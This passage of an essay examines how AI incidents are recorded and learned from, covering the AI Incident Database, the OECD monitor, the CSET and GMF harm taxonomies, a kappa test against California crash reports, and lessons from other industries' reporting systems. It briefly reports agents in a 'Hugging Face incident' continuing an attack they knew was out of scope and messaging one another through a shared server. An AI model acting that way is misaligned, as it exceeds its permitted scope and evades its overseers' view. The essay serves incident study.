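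None of these harms would normally reach the AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds of ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended behaviour. A law about catastrophes can reasonably exclude them, and other laws already deal with fraud and unlawful arrest. But these harms could be neglected if the same few officials are responsible for them as well as for catastrophes, and spend the year on catastrophes.

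People who give the Hugging Face incident most of their attention can reasonably reply that past damage is a poor guide to the importance of a warning, and that capable agents could cause much greater damage later. This justifies giving the incident more attention than the damage it directly caused would suggest, but it is little help in deciding how much more. The same reasoning applies at least as well to an eleven-month gap in protection against biological weapons.

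### When one event is enough

There is also a good argument for studying a single event closely. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz (1991) ask how organisations learn about things that seldom happen to them. An airline, for example, cannot wait until it has had many crashes to learn how to prevent them. They argue that it can learn more from the little history it has, in two main ways.

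A team can learn more from a single accident by studying the many decisions within it, since each is evidence about how the organisation works. If the team records only the outcome, it has just one observation. People with different jobs will notice different things in the same event and want different things from it, so it helps to collect several interpretations before settling on one.

The other is to study what nearly happened or might have happened. Near misses are more common than accidents, and people can also work through imagined versions of an event. March and colleagues warn that this evidence is ambiguous. When a pilot avoids a collision, an airline can reasonably conclude either that collisions are a danger or that its pilots are good at avoiding them.

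"Learning from Samples of One or Fewer" (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) distinguishes between reliable learning, in which people come to share a stable interpretation, and valid learning, in which the interpretation helps them predict and control what happens. An organisation can have the first without the second. A famous case makes agreement easier, so it is more likely to improve reliability than validity.

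The Hugging Face incident is unusually well suited to close study. The roughly 1,300 transcripts behind the outside investigators' report show agents continuing an attack they had recognised as out of scope. A thousand one-paragraph records of AI failures could not have shown this. Anthropic reran its own incidents, producing the alternative histories that March and colleagues could mostly only imagine.

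The method works when the question is how something happens, the records are detailed enough to rule out some explanations, and the mechanism could plausibly exist elsewhere. The fairness theorem that came out of the COMPAS dispute easily meets these conditions, because a mathematical result holds in every county. A finding that copies of one model will follow one another into an attack is less certain to hold for another company's model, but that company can test it.

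Studying one case more closely will not show how common such attacks are, or whether a government should hire more people to deal with AI agents or with voice-cloning scams. The 1,300 transcripts are not independent observations, because nearly all the agents came from one model and many of them read the same message board. Less detailed records are better for these questions, provided that someone collects them consistently.

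Close study also requires choosing an event, and March and colleagues' argument gives no reason to choose the famous one. The lapse in Anthropic's filters would be worth studying just as closely. One setting turned off both a safeguard and the record that would have shown it was off, and any company that gives its own staff or contractors special access could have made the same mistake.

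## Do incident databases and shared classifications work better?

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in late 2018, when companies were repeating one another's mistakes and nobody kept a shared record of them. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) presents it as a way for product managers, risk officers and engineers to look up what could go wrong before they release a system. Its incident numbers have since passed 1,600. A catalogue like this looks like the obvious solution if the problem with reference cases is that people remember too few of them.

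### From a news story to a record

Anyone can submit a source to the database, usually a news article. An editor stores it as a report and checks whether the event already has a record. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to treat a report as evidence and the incident record as their own short account of what happened. Editors add a later lawsuit or regulator's letter about the same event to the existing record instead of counting it as a new incident.

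To qualify, a source must describe a specific event in which an AI system helped to cause harm or nearly did. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it counts if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

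The database puts hazards that have not yet led to an event in a separate category, "issues". Anthropic's eleven-month lapse in its bioweapon filters would probably belong there, since Anthropic found no clear misuse. The database lists OpenAI's circling boat as an incident, but would probably not accept it under the current rules, which normally exclude failures that stay inside testing.

The editor then writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, adding "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts are in doubt. Editors record public allegations without ruling on every claim. They also follow a "cold-reader rule", which requires the record to make sense to someone who has never heard of the event. By contrast, the name of a reference case is useful only to people who already know the story.

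### Software, editors and crash investigators

The OECD's monitor replaces most of this editing with software. According to Ledford, a commercial news service gathers articles from around the world, groups them into incidents and classifies the harms automatically. At the time of that study, each incident's headline and summary came from the article on the most visited website.

Automation finds far more material. Ledford's search of the monitor returned 600 incidents affecting American workers over 19 months. The AI Incident Database had no label for workers, so Ledford searched its whole collection by keyword, read the results and found 57. But the two totals are not directly comparable, because the monitor's label covers engineers under pressure to build AI as well as people whose jobs AI changes.

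Software can also record one event as two incidents. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group and Account Bans Worldwide* (2025) and *Meta AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group Suspensions Worldwide* (2025) are both dated 25 June and appear to describe the same wave of wrongful suspensions. An editor at the AI Incident Database who noticed such a duplicate would merge the entries.

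The two catalogues also have different boundaries. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026) is about harm that followed when Meta used less AI. Campaigners found that abusive comments aimed at American lawmakers tripled after the company cut back automated moderation on Facebook. The AI Incident Database's editors would probably classify such a study as an issue, because it reports a pattern rather than a particular event.

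Aviation investigators can examine flight logs and study both the equipment and the people involved, and the results go into a shared database. McGregor credits this practice with part of the 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Neither catalogue has this access to evidence, and an editor who has only a newspaper article cannot ask an AI company for its logs.

The AI Incident Database tried to fill the gap by inviting companies to respond to incidents involving their systems. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found responses to only 5.8% of the incidents added since that effort began. But their paper, *From Incidents to Insights*, also describes one case that outsiders could study in depth, the first killing of a pedestrian by a self-driving car. Transport investigators had published their findings, and a researcher identified 24 separate sources of risk from the public reports.

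Richards and colleagues think the database is more useful for studying what happens after an incident. For example, they found that victims who could identify the company responsible were not necessarily more likely to get an answer from it. Some of the strongest demands for new laws followed deepfakes whose makers nobody could identify.

### One arrest under two schemes

Incident 72 in the AI Incident Database is the arrest of a Palestinian man in 2017. He had posted a picture of himself next to a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic, and Facebook's software translated the greeting into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him and released him when they realised the mistake. According to a news report in the database, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The picture also worried the police because attackers had used bulldozers before.

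The database lets outside groups add their own classification schemes, and McGregor designed it so that the schemes would not have to agree. The database resembles one kind of boundary object that Star and Griesemer described, a shared collection that each group can use for its own purposes. Two of the schemes treat the arrest very differently.

The first is the AI Harm Taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates harm that occurred from harm that might occur. It also separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which nobody can directly observe. An annotator would record the arrest as harm that occurred but might hesitate over whether to call it tangible or intangible. Anyone could see that the man was in custody, but whether his rights were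 violated is partly a matter of judgement.

The CSET entries in the AI Incident Database list the system's data as "user posts" and record "No" for whether the public sector was using it. That "No" makes sense if Facebook is considered the user. But the man went to jail because a police force relied on the translation, and anyone searching this field for government uses of AI would miss the case.

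The second scheme classifies Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor illustrate it with the same arrest in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. The annotator starts with the system's goal, translation, which is clear from the news. The annotator then looks up earlier translation incidents, such as one in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". Experts then add what they know about how such systems work and where they tend to fail.

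For the arrest, this leads to two technical causes, limited training data and distributional bias (skewed training examples). Annotators support each label with a passage from a report and mark the label "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines "known" as almost certain and "potential" as probable.

| | CSET harm taxonomy | Goals, Methods and Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Who suffered what harm, and in what setting? | What was the system for, and why did it fail? |
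| Entries for the arrest | Harm occurred; user posts as data; no public-sector use | Translation; neural network; limited training data and distributional bias |
| What it keeps | The consequences for the man | A likely technical cause and the evidence for it |
| What it drops | Most of the detail about why the translation failed | The harm, and what the police did |

Neither scheme has an obvious field for the fact that nobody who could read Arabic checked the post. An annotator could mention this in a written description, but users couldn't then filter for similar cases. The missing check may be the most useful fact in the record, because the police could have caught the error by asking one Arabic-speaking colleague, whereas Facebook would have needed a better translation system to prevent it.

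McGregor used the arrest as an example in 2021, imagining a risk officer at a social network that was about to launch automatic translation. The officer searches for "translate", finds the case, reads the attached articles and decides to label machine translations clearly. In this example the officer learns from the articles, and the search only has to find them.

### How reliable are the records?

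Most records have not had such careful treatment. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of more than 750 incidents, 214 had CSET's harm classification and 188 had GMF labels. An automated tool has since classified all the incidents under a third scheme, from MIT, but it cannot supply facts missing from the articles.

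Even careful annotation leaves some disagreement and uncertainty. Under CSET's scheme, two people classify each incident independently and others review the result, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because people's cultural and personal experience affects how they judge harm. In the GMF pilot, experts were nearly certain of only about half their labels.

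The larger problem is that both trackers rely on news coverage, so which events they record depends on what the press covers. Ledford found that incidents affecting workers were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes had drawn a lot of press, and doubted that this reflected workers' actual exposure to harm.

The number of articles attached to an incident is a poor guide to public interest, although McGregor once proposed it as a rough measure. The count depends on submitters' work as well as press coverage. The 2017 arrest has 26 articles, according to the AI Incident Database's *Report 1301* page. In mid-August 2026, the Hugging Face incident was far better known than the arrest but had only 12.

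#### A test against official figures

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the database could show how a risk changes over time. They chose self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. They assigned each month a phase modelled on those used to study epidemics, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", once using the database and once using the state's reports.

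The two agreed in 15.3% of 85 months, or 13 months. Some agreement would happen by luck, and given how often each source produced each phase, the researchers expected 9.7%, or about eight months. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the database was almost no help in identifying which phase the official figures showed.

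Part of this low score was unavoidable. The database had no self-driving incident in 46 of the 85 months, so those months were assigned to the phase "no evidenced occurrence". California had at least one collision every month, so the two sources could not agree in those 46 months. This alone limited kappa to about 0.40. In the other 39 months, the sources agreed only a third of the time.

The two counts also cover somewhat different events. The state counts every collision, however minor, involving companies testing in California. The database includes Tesla crashes, in which a human was supposed to be supervising, and some events in other states. The counts would probably have differed somewhat even if journalists had covered every serious accident. This is also a good reason not to use press-based counts to measure safety.

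Incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how much a system was used. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles of autonomous driving appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the number of incidents to more driving rather than worse driving. That is plausible, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). Most other uses of AI have no equivalent of official mileage figures, so nobody can make even this rough adjustment for them.

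The researchers did better when they read the articles, identifying Waymo's first recorded incident in California in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. Two of these dates marked important changes in the official figures. The researchers already knew the industry's history, so the test was not blind, but it suggests that the database holds useful information beyond the counts.

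People still want incident counts. Early in 2026 a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Abraham and colleagues cite this as a reason to be careful with such statements. The claim the newspaper repeated was based partly on press coverage.

### Matching planned uses to past incidents

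A company can learn from the database without reliable counts, but it needs to find the relevant records. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a method developed by Trustible, which sells AI governance software and sponsors the database.

Trustible finds relevant incidents by comparing what AI systems are used for. Searching by product name works badly because a popular model will have incidents from many unrelated uses, and the most relevant incident may involve a different model. For each incident, an AI model writes a short statement of what the system was for, as someone might have written it before the incident. It also writes a similar statement for each of a company's planned uses. Software then turns the statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and looks for the closest matches.

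Kornilova and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that reproduced code without a licence. The method could show this incident to a company planning a different coding assistant, even if the two descriptions share few words.

Kornilova and colleagues report no accuracy figures. A fair test would have experts read a sample of planned uses and mark which past incidents are relevant. Researchers could then measure how many of those incidents the software finds and how much irrelevant material it returns. They could also check whether companies change their plans after seeing the results. Until somebody runs such tests, the method is sensible but supported by only one good example. Kornilova and colleagues also warn that the AI may misstate a system's purpose, and that finding no match does not mean a use is safe.

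Confidentiality is a harder problem because companies often keep details of their AI systems secret for commercial, legal or security reasons. The method therefore uses only what they are willing to put in an inventory. A statement of purpose is practical because it reveals relatively little, but many important risks come from the details it leaves out.

If an AI company plans to measure how well its model can hack, the method should find both the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's break-ins, because the purposes behind them closely resemble the company's. If a bank wants agents to process invoices and lets them share a server that supplies software, the method would probably return incidents about invoices or payments. The bank would miss the warning it most needs from the Hugging Face incident, that agents can use such a server to exchange messages, because the warning is unrelated to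 the agents' purpose.

The method could therefore partly replace the habit of citing one famous case. It would help a hospital or an employer find failures in work like its own, which the Hugging Face incident hardly resembles. A manager who wanted to persuade colleagues would probably still tell the story of one matching case, but would at least have chosen it for its relevance.

### Lessons from nine industries

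Better searching cannot find incidents that nobody reported. Wei and Heim studied how nine American industries collect incident reports: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that one system rarely both helps people learn and holds them responsible, because fear of fines discourages reporting. An industry may need a separate system for each purpose.

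Aviation's voluntary reporting system is the usual model for learning from incidents. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes their names, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Such systems can also collect near misses, which are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm.

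The American rail regulator copied the aviation system, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some later left because they thought it didn't work. Wei and Heim are unsure whether AI companies would behave more like airlines or railways. They point out that AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information. They also note that the industry has almost none of the trade unions that help to run some of aviation's other programmes. These seem good reasons to expect AI companies to behave more like railways.

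Compulsory reporting doesn't rely on volunteers, but its effect depends heavily on the law's wording. After American states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. States that removed this exemption also had 13.1% fewer complaints about breaches. Companies would presumably leave AI incidents unreported too if an AI law had a similar gap.

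Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from keeping incident records, because a careful account of how a product hurt somebody would help a plaintiff's lawyer. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the original hope was for companies and governments to run their own databases and share the contents, but that this has not happened. Doctors worry about lawsuits too. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

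McGregor advises companies to collect incidents privately and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. McGregor also advises governments to start with security incidents, because they already know how to share information about software flaws and would meet less political resistance there. This advice is realistic but has drawbacks. If companies keep their records private, their competitors will keep repeating the same mistakes. If governments begin with security, they will collect more cases like the Hugging Face incident and leave wrongful arrests for later.

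### What a catalogue and a story can each do

CSET's *AI Incident Collection* describes a trade-off between structured data, which is easier to analyse, and context, which helps people understand an event but rarely fits into database fields. A security chief can use a catalogue to learn about incidents that never became famous. With reliable reporting and a denominator, it could also show whether a problem is growing.

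A story can explain how one event led to another and why the people involved thought their decisions were reasonable. It is also much easier to remember and to use in an argument than a set of labels. The labels for the 2017 arrest identify a translation error, but readers need the story to learn how that error led to the arrest.

Incident catalogues and close studies of single incidents would work better if people used each to improve the other. A company could search a catalogue to decide which incidents to study closely, and those studies could show which fields the catalogue lacks. The arrest suggests adding a field for who relied on a system's output and whether they could have checked it, and the Hugging Face incident suggests adding one for whether agents could communicate with one another. Editors could often fill in the first from newspaper reports, but they would usually need a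 company to share its logs to fill in the second.
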